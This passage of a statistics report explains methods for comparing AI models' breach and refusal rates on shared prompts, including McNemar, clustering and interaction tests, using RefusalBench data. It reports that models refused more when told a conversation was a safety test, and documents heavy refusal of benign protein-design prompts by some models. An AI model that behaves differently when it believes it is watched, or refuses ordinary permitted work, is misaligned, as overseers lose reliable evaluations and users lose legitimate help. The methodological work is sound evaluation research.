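C is the number of breaches by one model, R is the number of models that breached on one prompt, and T is the total number of breaches. Prompts on which all or none of the models breached add nothing to the denominator. For the 200-prompt table, Q is 256/36 = 7.11, the same as McNemar's statistic. With more than two models, the evaluator compares Q with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of models.

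Weidener and colleagues used Cochran's Q test on three successive versions of Claude Opus and got Q = 212.43, far beyond chance. But Q doesn't estimate the size of any difference or show which models differ, so they also ran McNemar's test on each pair. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were practically identical, and 4.7 refused more. Q's usual p-value also assumes that all pairs of models are about equally correlated, so it can be misleading when some models are much more alike than others, such as three versions of one model and a fourth from another company. Running only the pairwise tests avoids that assumption.

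The treatment can also be something other than the model, such as a note placed before the prompt. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, sent each model the same prompts with five different opening notes. They used Cochran's Q to compare all five notes, then McNemar's test to compare the two that mattered most. Telling a model that the conversation was a safety test raised refusal rates on harmful prompts in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 13.8 percentage points.

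Testing many pairs of models produces false positives. Seven models make 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally safe, about one pair would still reach p < 0.05. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports significant differences in 14 of 21 pairs, without correcting for multiple comparisons. It used Mann–Whitney tests, which treat the two models' results as independent samples. If the models shared their prompts, as is usual, ignoring the pairing probably hid some real differences, while the lack of correction may have added false ones, so the true count could be higher or lower than 14.

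The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m for m tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With four models there are six pairs, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0083. The mid-p value of 0.0076 from the 200 prompts would pass and the exact value of 0.0113 would not, so the evaluator should choose the exact or mid-p version of the test before looking at the results.

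For all 21 intervals to be right at once with 95% confidence, each must extend about 3.04 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The 8-point gap would then have an interval of −1 to 17 points.

The best way to limit this loss of power is to run fewer tests. A company that only wants to know whether its new model is safer than each of six rivals needs six comparisons, not all 21. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* separates 28 comparisons planned in writing before the main data collection from the exploratory ones, and reports Holm's correction both for those 28 and for all 40.

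### Difficulty groups and replicates

In a stratified design, models A and B receive different prompts, so there are no pairs to compare. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines results from the difficulty groups into one odds ratio. For each group, it multiplies A's breaches by B's safe responses and divides by the group's total number of responses. It then repeats the calculation with the models swapped, adds up each set of results across the groups, and divides the first sum by the second.

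Suppose each model receives 100 prompts from each group in the running example. A breaches on 15, 40 and 65, and B on 5, 30 and 55. The groups are the same size, so the divisions cancel:

(15 × 95 + 40 × 70 + 65 × 45)/(5 × 85 + 30 × 60 + 55 × 35) = 1.72

The odds ratios within the groups are 3.4, 1.6 and 1.5, so 1.72 is a weighted average of different values. The method works best when the ratios are similar. If A is worse on easy prompts and better on hard ones, the effects can cancel, and the test may detect no difference. The method works well with many small groups, though, and Fagerland and colleagues point out that if each prompt is its own group, the Mantel–Haenszel statistic is the same as McNemar's.

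Replicates create a different difficulty. With five responses per prompt, each outcome is a share such as 4/5, and McNemar's test needs a single yes or no. A sign-flip test handles shares:

1. On each prompt, subtract B's share of breaches from A's.
2. Average these differences over all the prompts.
3. Reverse the sign of each difference with probability one half, and average again.
4. Repeat step 3 about 10,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

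The sign-flip test works because, if the models behave identically on every prompt, swapping their names on some prompts changes nothing. With one response per model on each prompt, this is the exact McNemar test. If the models differ on particular prompts but are equal on average, the p-value is only approximate, which matters mainly for small sets of prompts. The test also needs enough prompts on which the models' results differ. With five such prompts, there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

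### Regression

Regression can compare many models at once and adjust for other features of the test. The basic logistic model for paired data is

log-odds of a breach = difficulty of the prompt + effect of the model

Ordinary logistic regression greatly overstates the odds ratio if it estimates a separate difficulty for each of the 200 prompts. With two models and one response from each per prompt, it squares the odds ratio, giving 2.6² = 6.8 instead of 2.6. More prompts don't help because each one adds another difficulty to estimate.

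Conditional logistic regression avoids estimating the prompts' difficulties. It takes the number of breaches on each prompt as given and uses only which models they came from. For the 200 prompts, its estimate is 2.6. The evaluator can add features that vary within a prompt, such as the language or the system prompt, but can't estimate the effect of anything that stays the same across it, such as the hazard category. The method doesn't estimate jailbreak rates, and it discards every prompt on which all the models had the same outcome.

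A mixed logistic model treats prompt difficulties as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation. It can use every prompt, include hazard categories and estimate overall rates. Its odds ratio also compares models on the same prompt. With the prompt standard deviation of 1.74 from *Same Model, Different Weakness*, again assuming a log-odds scale, a within-prompt odds ratio of 2.6 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.95 for the overall rates.

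The bell curve describes many safety benchmarks poorly, because most prompts almost never succeed and a few almost always do. A more serious problem is that a mixed model with prompt effects alone assumes the gap between the AI models, in log-odds, is the same on every prompt. If the gap varies, collecting extra responses per prompt makes the interval narrower than the number of prompts can justify. Letting the AI model effect vary by prompt fixes this, but the evaluator needs enough data to estimate that variation.

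Garg and colleagues chose generalised estimating equations (GEE), which fit a logistic regression for the overall rates and then correct the standard errors for correlation between responses to the same prompt. For the 200 prompts, GEE gives the population-averaged odds ratio of 1.48. It doesn't assume any particular distribution of prompt difficulty, but its standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups of correlated responses.

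### Replicates and templates are not new prompts

Statistical software treats each row of data as separate evidence unless the analyst specifies otherwise. Suppose the evaluator collects five responses per prompt from each model, and every model repeats itself exactly. Among all 1,000 pairs, 130 are discordant in one direction and 50 in the other. McNemar's statistic rises from 7.1 to 35.6, although the repeated responses tell the evaluator nothing about any other prompt.

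In RefusalBench, each model answered 141 prompts five times. Weidener and colleagues matched the individual trials of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and found 112 pairs in which only the newer version refused and 1 in which only the older one did. When they reduced each prompt to its majority outcome, the split was 23 to 0. That is still very strong evidence, with an exact p-value of about 2 in 10 million, but a borderline result could easily have lost significance. Matching by trial number was also arbitrary, because trial 3 of one version and trial 3 of the other have only the prompt in common. Averaging the replicates on each prompt avoids this problem and uses more of the data than a majority vote does.

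Different prompts can also be related. Garg and colleagues collected 23,880 responses to harmful requests, all based on 199 English originals. They translated the originals into five languages, combined each version with five notes, and gave the resulting prompts to four models. A request that is easy to refuse in Hindi is probably easy to refuse in Tamil, so the team grouped the responses by original.

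Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used mathematics problems built from templates to measure the effect of ignoring such groups. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten variants each of ten templates. Nominal 95% intervals that assumed independence were about the same width in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

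The standard measure of this loss is the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so ten variants per template give a design effect of 7.7, and 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. For software engineering tasks grouped by repository, ρ was only about 0.04. The design effect therefore depends heavily on how similar the members of a group are. Qiu's figures come from tests of ability, so evaluators need their own estimate of ρ for safety prompts.

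In a paired comparison, the relevant ρ is the correlation of the differences between the models. It can be much lower than the correlation of the scores because taking differences cancels the difficulty that the models share, but even a modest ρ matters. If the 200 prompts are ten versions each of 20 requests and the differences have a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The interval of 2.2 to 13.8 points widens to −1.7 to 17.7, and the evidence that A is worse is no longer convincing.

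To calculate a clustered standard error directly:

1. Subtract the average difference between the models from each prompt's difference.
2. Add up the results within each group.
3. Square the group totals and add them together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

Evaluators can also resample whole groups with a bootstrap, or flip the signs of whole groups in a sign-flip test. All of these methods need a fair number of groups. In Qiu's experiment, bootstrap intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. For the software tasks, they contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and 0% with one, because resampling a single group can't show how groups differ. Qiu got more reliable intervals by estimating ρ from earlier results on the same kind of test and widening the ordinary interval accordingly.

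Jailbreak tests often combine every request with every attack template, so each prompt belongs to two groups. An attack may work unusually well on one model, and clustering by request alone does not account for this. The evaluator can instead use two-way clustering or a mixed model with effects for both request and template.

When nobody knows which prompts belong together, software can group them by similarity of meaning. Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* and estimate one success probability for each group. This stops 50 near-copies from dominating a result. But it assumes that prompts with similar meanings succeed equally often, and small changes of wording can greatly change how often a prompt succeeds.

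### Clustering by prompt or by model

The right grouping also depends on the conclusion. Weidener and colleagues estimated how much more often Anthropic's models refuse than other companies' models, using 12,684 responses from 18 models and adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk. The odds ratio was 21.03, but its interval depended on how they grouped the responses:

| Responses grouped by | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
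|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 21.03 | 14.58 to 30.34 |
| Model | 21.03 | 5.70 to 77.55 |

Grouping by prompt treats the prompts as a sample and the models as fixed, so the narrow interval suits a claim about how these 18 models would behave on other prompts of the same kind. A claim about the companies would also cover future models, such as Anthropic's next release, so it has to treat the models as a sample too, which gives the wider interval. Only four of the 18 models are Anthropic's, and testing them on more prompts wouldn't enlarge that sample. Weidener and colleagues call the wider interval the honest answer. In a mixed model, they also found that models accounted for about three times as much variance as prompts (2.70 against 0.85).

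Even the wide interval may be too narrow. Qiu notes that clustered standard errors are biased downwards when there are few clusters, and the four Anthropic models are hardly independent, since three of them refused 75.0%, 75.0% and 74.6% of the time. The direction of the effect seems secure, because even 5.70 is a large odds ratio, but its size is very uncertain.

### Generalising beyond the tested prompts

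In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the same problem with words, the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test a few words on many people and then draw conclusions about the whole language. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment Clark used, in which people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One researcher picks a set of each, tests enough people, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results will replicate with new participants as long as the words stay the same, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

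In a jailbreak test, prompts correspond to the words in a language experiment, and repeated responses correspond to the participants. A thousand responses to each of ten prompts can establish which model is safer on those ten prompts, but they provide very little evidence about other prompts.

Ball and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at counting the items in random lists changed with the wording, using 500 lists per condition. On lists of 15, rewording the question raised accuracy from 61.2% to 88.6%. On lists of 20, replacing the words "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it from 48.2% to 29.6%. The usual interval for these figures is only about ±3 to ±4 points, because it covers the random choice of lists but not the wording. Newer models may count more reliably, but refusals can depend on wording too, as the 13.8-point effect of Garg and colleagues' note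 shows.

The paired methods in this section avoid the fallacy when generalizing to other prompts from the same source. But the interval of 2.2 to 13.8 points doesn't account for differences between prompt sources, or for the effect of a single system prompt or attack template shared by all 200 prompts. To account for these, the evaluator has to vary the sources, system prompts and templates, and cluster by them.

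If the question is about a fixed list of prompts, only the randomness of the responses matters. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They estimate a probability distribution for each prompt's refusal rate from repeated responses, then combine the distributions into an average, a worst case, or a count of prompts above a threshold.

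Estimating the refusal rate on the worst prompt, the one the model is least likely to refuse, takes many responses. If a model refuses all five times on each of 100 harmful prompts, and the evaluator starts by assuming that every refusal rate is equally likely, the median estimate for the worst prompt's refusal rate is only about 44%. The estimate is low mostly because of the starting assumption, since five responses are too few to rule out a low rate on any one prompt and there are 100 chances for one to be low. Kher and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini behaved much the same on nearly all of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test set. An analysis that pooled information across prompts would use that similarity, but theirs treats each prompt separately.

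### Small samples and rates near zero

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions to measure how often this interval contains the true rate. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

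The failure is most obvious at 0% and 100%, where the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. In SomaliBench Eval, two refusal rates were exactly 100%, so every bootstrap resample also gave 100%. The study reports Wilson intervals for those two rates. A Wilson interval contains all the true rates that are consistent with the observed result, and for 100 refusals out of 100 it runs from 96% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees its coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

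Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that existing methods for a paired difference performed inadequately, and the standard one can produce limits outside the possible range. His alternative combines the two models' Wilson intervals and allows for the correlation between the models' outcomes. For the 200-prompt table it gives 2.1 to 13.8 points, almost the same as the simple formula. The choice of method matters much more in small tests. If neither model breaches on any of 20 prompts, the simple interval runs from 0 to 0, while a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior on the table's four cells gives about ±12 points.

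Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons, which clearly beat the alternatives they tried in simulations. However, their main simulations favored the Bayesian method by drawing the true rates from the same uniform distribution it assumes. They report that it generally did no worse than the standard method when the true rates came from other distributions. An evaluator who expects breach rates near 1% should still check how much the prior affects the result. After no breaches in 20 prompts, for example, a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 1/22, or 4.5%.

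Zero breaches is a common and welcome result, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no breaches in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing none is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n for all but the smallest tests.

| Prompts tested, no breaches | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
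| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Here too, the prompts have to be independent. RefusalBench includes 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse, each run five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, and Weidener and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100%. But if a model's five responses to each prompt always agree, the effective sample size is 15 and the lower limit falls to about 80%.

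Rare breaches also make it hard to tell two models apart. If B never fails on a prompt that A handles safely, the chi-squared version of McNemar's test needs four prompts on which only A fails to reach p < 0.05. The mid-p version needs five and the exact version six. If A's true breach rate is 1% and B's is 0%, 200 prompts would produce about two such failures.

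## When does a valid comparison require that models and prompts do not interact?

Models and prompts interact when the gap between two models changes from one kind of prompt to another. Additivity is the absence of this block-by-treatment interaction, so the gap is the same in every block. Both terms depend on the scale, because a gap that stays constant in percentage points usually varies in odds, and vice versa.

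Suppose model A's odds of a breach are double model B's on every prompt:

| B's rate | A's rate | Rate difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points | 2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 2 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points | 2 |

The models and prompts do not interact when the comparison uses odds, but they interact strongly when it uses percentage points, since the gap on medium-difficulty prompts is about seven times the gap on the hardest. In the running example, the interaction is in odds instead of percentage points. A's rate is 10 points higher than B's in every group, but its odds are 3.4 times B's on easy prompts and only 1.5 times on hard ones.

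Some interactions survive any change of scale. Suppose A breaches on 30% of both easy and hard prompts, while B breaches on 10% of easy ones and 50% of hard ones. B is safer on easy prompts and less safe on hard ones, and no rescaling can change which of two rates is higher. Statisticians call this a qualitative or crossing interaction. The overall winner then depends on the mix of prompts:

| Easy / hard prompts | A's rate | B's rate | B minus A |
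|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| 50% / 50% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 20% / 80% | 30% | 42% | +12 points |

Here the ranking flips when the evaluator picks another mix of prompts, even though both models receive the same prompts and every rate is correct. This differs from the reversal at the start of the report, which happened because the two models received different mixes.

### Which conclusions need additivity?

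Comparing two models' average rates is valid even when models and prompts interact. If the evaluator draws prompts at random from a population and sends each one to both models, the mean of the differences estimates the average gap over that population, even if the gap varies widely from prompt to prompt. Interaction makes the estimate noisier, but the paired standard error already accounts for this because it is calculated from the observed differences.

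In the crossing case with an even mix, the gap is −20 points on half the prompts and +20 on the other half, so Var(δ), the variance of the true gap across prompts, is 0.04. The expected difference is zero, which is correct for this population. The paired variance is 0.42/n, so 200 prompts give an interval of about ±9 points. The comparison is valid, but pairing doesn't make it more precise, because A's rate doesn't depend on difficulty and the covariance is zero. Taking exactly 100 easy and 100 hard prompts lowers the variance to 0.38/n.

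McNemar's test also remains valid when models and prompts interact. On average, 21% of prompts breach only model A and 21% breach only model B, so the discordant pairs split evenly, as they should when the overall rates are equal.

A single odds ratio applies to every prompt only if model and prompt effects are additive on the log-odds scale. In this example, A's odds are 3.9 times B's on easy prompts and 0.43 times B's on hard ones, but the same discordant pairs give an estimate of 0.21/0.21 = 1, which is wrong for every prompt in the test.

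A difference in rates between two models can be applied to another mix of prompts without reweighting only if the difference in percentage points is the same for every prompt. If the odds ratio is constant instead, the same model will have the higher rate on any mix, but the size of the difference will vary. An evaluator who measured a 16.7-point gap on prompts of middling difficulty would then greatly overestimate the gap on very easy prompts by assuming it stayed the same.

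The claim that one model is safer on every kind of prompt requires only that the gap between the models never changes sign, which is a much weaker condition than additivity. An average gap can't establish this, however narrow its uncertainty interval, but readers often treat it as if it does.

### When a regression picks the weights

In a stratified test the models receive different prompts, so one model may receive more than the other. Suppose the evaluator collects 100 responses in each block of the crossing case. In the easy block, each model supplies 50. In the hard block, the budget for B runs out early, so A supplies 90 and B supplies 10. The correct difference between the models' rates is zero for an even mix of easy and hard prompts.

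Pooling everything gives A 30% and B 16.7%, which makes B look 13.3 points safer. An analyst who notices the imbalance might add block effects to a regression:

score = block effect + model effect

This looks like the obvious fix, yet it still puts B about 9 points ahead. Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, set out the reason. The regression averages the differences within blocks, but it weights each block by its share of the data times p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the block's responses that come from one of the models. With two blocks of equal size, the shares cancel:

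[0.25 × (−20) + 0.09 × (+20)]/(0.25 + 0.09) = −9.4 points

The easy block gets 74% of the weight, and the evaluator never chose that.

*Trading-off Bias and Variance* (2021) explains that regression with block effects gives less weight to the least balanced blocks, which often lowers the variance. In this example, its standard error is 7.2 points, compared with 9.1 for averaging the two blocks equally. That reduction would be worthwhile if the gap were the same in both blocks, but here it comes with nine points of bias.

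According to *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020), the bias disappears if either the gap or p(1 − p) is the same in every block. Paired and complete block designs meet the second condition because every model answers every prompt. This is no longer guaranteed when responses are missing and the analyst keeps the incomplete prompts.

With three or more models, a comparison of models A and B could also be affected by how model C behaves on hard prompts. Hazlett and Shinkre cite work showing that when a regression estimates several treatments at once, the estimate for one can include effects of the others.

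The evaluator can fix this with the ordinary stratified estimate, which averages the within-block differences using weights chosen in advance. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) recommends this estimate, with weights equal to block size. It notes that several evaluations of similar programmes for unemployed workers had used block effects although the treated share varied. Hazlett and Shinkre also endorse a regression that gives each block its own gap and then averages the gaps. It loses some precision, though little when there are few blocks and many responses.

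### What belongs in the error term?

Analysis of variance judges the difference between models against the mean square error. With two models and one response each, this comes to

mean square error = [Var(δ) + W_A + W_B]/2

Var(δ) comes from interaction and W from luck, and without replicates nothing in the data can separate them.

Whether the error term should include the interaction between models and prompts depends on the estimand. If the prompts are a sample, it should, because the gaps between models would differ in another sample. If the conclusion covers only a fixed list of prompts, including the interaction makes the error term too large. The test is then conservative, with a false positive rate below the nominal 5%, and it misses more real differences.

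In the crossing case, the interval for a fixed list of prompts is 5% too wide with one response per prompt and 24% too wide with five. The excess grows because extra responses reduce the random noise in each prompt's average but not the interaction between models and prompts.

Some analysts make the opposite mistake when they have replicates. They estimate the random variation among a model's responses to the same prompt, then use that variation alone as the error. This is appropriate for a claim about a fixed list of prompts, but for a claim about new prompts it makes the interval 19% too narrow with five responses and 43% too narrow with twenty.

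### Fisher and Neyman in 1935

Statisticians argued over this question in 1935, when Jerzy Neyman presented a paper on agricultural experiments to the Royal Statistical Society in London and Fisher opened the discussion by attacking it. The two had been on fairly good terms until then, but they never reconciled.

Fisher and Neyman disagreed about what "no difference" means. Fisher's null hypothesis is that the treatments give identical results on every plot. Neyman's is that they give equal results on average over the whole field, even if each does better on some plots. Neyman argued that it doesn't matter to a farmer choosing a variety whether two varieties react a little differently to local soil. In the crossing case with an even mix, Neyman's hypothesis is true and Fisher's is false.

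Neyman claimed that the standard F-test, which divides the mean square for treatments by the mean square error, was sound for randomised blocks but tended to find differences that weren't there in Latin squares. Fisher replied that the test addressed a different question from Neyman's, though Neyman's might be the more important one.

Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, rechecked Neyman's algebra almost eighty years later and found that he had left the interaction between blocks and treatments out of the expected error. In their example with two blocks of two plots, both treatments average 17.5 over the field, but one is 1.5 higher than the other in the first block and 1.5 lower in the second. The expected mean square error is 215.9 and the expected treatment mean square is 213.6, whereas Neyman's formula would have made them equal.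 By Neyman's logic, the test for randomised blocks therefore tends to be conservative, while the test for Latin squares can be either conservative or too liberal.

Sabbaghi and Rubin also show that the logic itself fails, because these expected values don't determine how often the test gives a false alarm. In one of their 4 × 4 Latin squares, the treatments make no difference, fourteen plots yield 0 and two yield 1. The F ratio can take only two values and neither reaches the 5% threshold, so the test never rejects. A small jailbreak test with few breaches produces similar data, which is a good reason to use the methods for rare outcomes rather than an F-test.

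Fisher was the only discussant who noticed that an equation was wrong, and he never said what was missing from it. He and Neyman fell out over the calculation, which apparently nobody checked.

Later writers disagreed about how useful an average is when the gap varies. In 1958, David Cox thought it might not be very helpful, because our understanding stays very incomplete until we find out why the gap varies. Oscar Kempthorne wanted experimenters to look for a scale on which the gap is constant. In his example, a treatment adds 5 to the square root of every yield, which means it adds 75 to 125 on plots that would otherwise have yielded 25 to 100, but only 55 to 65 on plots that would have yielded 9 to 16. Two experimenters with different land would agree on the treatment's effect only if they reported it in square roots. Kempthorne admitted that a farmer would struggle with square roots,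 and log-odds are similarly hard to use for anyone deciding which model to deploy.

Sabbaghi and Rubin don't think an additive scale is necessary, but they agree with Cox that a test of the average is not particularly useful when interactions are large. That seems too strong for a deployment decision, because a company that knows its mix of requests and must pick one model needs the average over that mix. Kempthorne made a similar distinction in 1952, when he wrote that Neyman's hypothesis suits experiments on a particular batch of material intended for production and Fisher's suits research into why treatments behave as they do.

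Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, shows that the usual tests can reject Neyman's hypothesis without rejecting Fisher's, even though models that differ on average must differ on at least one prompt. In 1,000 simulated experiments with 50 units per treatment, the tests rejected only Neyman's hypothesis in 15 and only Fisher's in none. The same paradox occurs in matched-pair and stratified experiments.

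The effect is usually slight in paired tests of models. On the 200-prompt table from the previous section, the 8-point gap is 2.67 standard errors from zero by McNemar's test, which calculates the error as if the models were equal, and 2.72 by the ordinary interval. But the effect does make a non-significant sign-flip test poor evidence that two models behave identically.

### Why checks for interaction often miss it

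An interaction takes more prompts to detect than an overall difference of the same size. With the variances of the crossing case and half the prompts easy and half hard, detecting an overall gap of 10 points between the models with 80% power takes about 300 shared prompts. Detecting a 10-point change in that gap from easy to hard prompts takes about 1,200, because the estimate is one noisy difference subtracted from another, each based on half the data. A 5-point change takes nearly 4,800.

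The most direct check uses replicates to compare the two quantities in Wang's correction, which are the variance of the observed gaps and the part of it due to luck. With five responses per prompt, these are 0.116 and 0.076 in the crossing case, a ratio of 1.5. Without interaction, the ratio would be about 1. The check detects any pattern of variation, including patterns unrelated to difficulty, but it can't identify the prompts responsible.

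John Tukey's test of 1949 was designed for tables with a single result in each cell. It looks for one particular pattern, in which the gaps between treatments widen or narrow steadily as the blocks get harder:

1. Estimate how far each block and each treatment lies above or below the overall average.
2. Multiply the two figures for every cell.
3. Test whether the leftover variation rises or falls with these products.

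The test uses only one degree of freedom for the interaction, so it needs little data. But it is useless for two models with one yes-or-no response each, because it then amounts to testing whether one model's scores vary more than the other's, and the variance of yes-or-no scores depends only on the overall rate. In the running example the variances are 0.24 and 0.21, so with enough prompts the test would report an interaction in percentage points that doesn't exist. In the crossing case both variances are 0.21, so the test would miss the interaction. The test is better suited to a table of rates with difficulty groups as rows and several models as columns.

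For a stratified design, the Breslow–Day test checks whether the odds ratio is the same in every group. It uses the combined Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio to calculate how many breaches to expect from each model in each group, then adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by its variance. With 100 prompts per model per group, the crossing case gives 20.8 on one degree of freedom, which is very strong evidence that the odds ratios differ, even though the combined odds ratio is exactly 1. The running example gives only 1.9 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.39). Its interaction in odds is real and not small, but the test would usually miss it with 600 responses.

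Neither test shows whether the gap changes sign, which is usually what matters most to someone choosing a model. Gail and Simon's test of 1985 does. It is the most widely used one for this purpose, according to *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020), and is easy to do by hand:

1. In each group, divide the difference between the models by its standard error and square the result.
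2. Add up the squares for the groups in which A did worse, and separately for those in which B did worse.
3. Compare the smaller total with a threshold, which at the 5% level is 2.71 for two groups and 4.23 for three.

With 100 prompts per model per group, the crossing case gives totals of 13.3 and 8.7, and the smaller total has a p-value of about 0.002. But the test can miss a crossing when the difference in one direction is small. If B were 5 points worse on hard prompts instead of 20, the smaller total would be about 0.6 and the test would not detect the crossing.

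Simulations in *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) confirm that crossings are generally much harder to detect than differences in size. The power of Gail and Simon's test also fell when the number of groups rose from 20 to 50, which is another reason to use few difficulty groups. Newer tests can do better. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that on the data Gail and Simon analysed, their test gives p = 0.088 and a later test gives p = 0.040. In the simulations of *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017), a newer test was the most powerful when more than one group had an effect in the opposite direction to the rest.

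A mixed model with varying slopes, in which the gap between AI models differs from prompt to prompt, is the most informative approach and the most demanding. With two AI models and one response from each per prompt, the data reduce to four counts with a fixed total, so they provide only three independent numbers. The mixed model has at least four unknowns (two rates, the spread of difficulty and the spread of the gap), so adding prompts cannot identify them all. Repeated responses to each prompt, more AI models or informative prompt features can make them identifiable.

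A non-significant test for interaction is weak grounds for assuming additivity. It's usually safer to assume that the gap between models varies across prompts and to draw only conclusions that allow for this.

### How much models and prompts interact in practice

The best evidence on the log-odds scale comes from the study of 192 models by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. In the two-parameter model of item response theory, the log-odds gap between two AI models on a prompt is

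a × (θ_A − θ_B)

where a is the prompt's discrimination and θ is each model's ability. The gap is therefore the same on every prompt only if every prompt has the same a. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that restriction and rejected it on all eight safety benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold.

That is a large departure from equal discrimination. If a ranges from 0.3 to 3 and two models differ by 0.5 in ability, the odds ratio between them is about 1.2 on the least discriminating prompts and 4.5 on the most discriminating. Some of the tenfold range must be estimation noise, because the highest discriminations replicated poorly when the team split its models in half. But Spagliardi and colleagues, using a partly different set of benchmarks, also found that discrimination varied too much to treat as equal. Its standard deviation ranged from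 46% of the mean on SimpleSafety to 97% on the biology questions of WMDP.

As long as every prompt's discrimination, a, is positive, the model with the higher ability has the better odds on every prompt, and differences in a change only the margin. Unequal discrimination is therefore not evidence of crossing, where the models' order reverses from one prompt to another. Crossings must come from something that a single ability score doesn't capture.

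Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench from 47 matched triples. The three prompts in a triple set the same protein-design task but name different target proteins. Each triple has one prompt in each of three risk tiers: benign (an ordinary human protein), borderline (a protein from a high-priority pathogen) and dual-use (a protein from an organism or toxin under special controls). Each of the 19 models received all 141 prompts five times in May 2026. Because the task is the same within each triple, a difference between tiers can't come from a different mix of tasks.

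Over all models together, refusals rose from 20.0% on benign prompts to 33.6% on borderline and 41.8% on dual-use ones. Hardly any single model looks like that average:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | Dual-use minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 23 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 67 points |
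| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 30 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 79 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 38 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 13 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refusal rates within about a percentage point of Opus 4.6's in every tier. The other nine models refused less than 5% of the time overall and less than 9% in every tier.

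The last column is Youden's J, which Weidener and colleagues use to measure how well a model's refusals distinguish the tiers. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by overall refusal rate and first by J. Kimi K2.6 refuses nearly everything, so it has the highest refusal rate but a J near zero. The difference between two models' J values measures the interaction between model and tier in percentage points. Kimi's refusal rate is 88.5 points higher than Grok's on benign prompts but only 13.6 points higher on dual-use ones, and this change of 75 points equals the difference between their J values.

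The change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 shows how an overall gap can hide differences between types of prompt. The refusal rate rose by 16 points overall, and about nine tenths of that rise came from benign prompts. The rate on benign prompts rose by 43 points, while the rate on dual-use prompts could not rise because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

Whether GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 refuses more depends on the kind of prompt. GPT-5.5 refused more of the benign prompts, by 25 percentage points, but fewer of the borderline ones, by 40 points, and fewer of the dual-use ones, by 12 points. The order also depends on the type of task. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of scripting prompts and 57% of structure-prediction prompts, while Opus 4.6 refused just under half of scripting prompts, a lower rate than it had on most design tasks.

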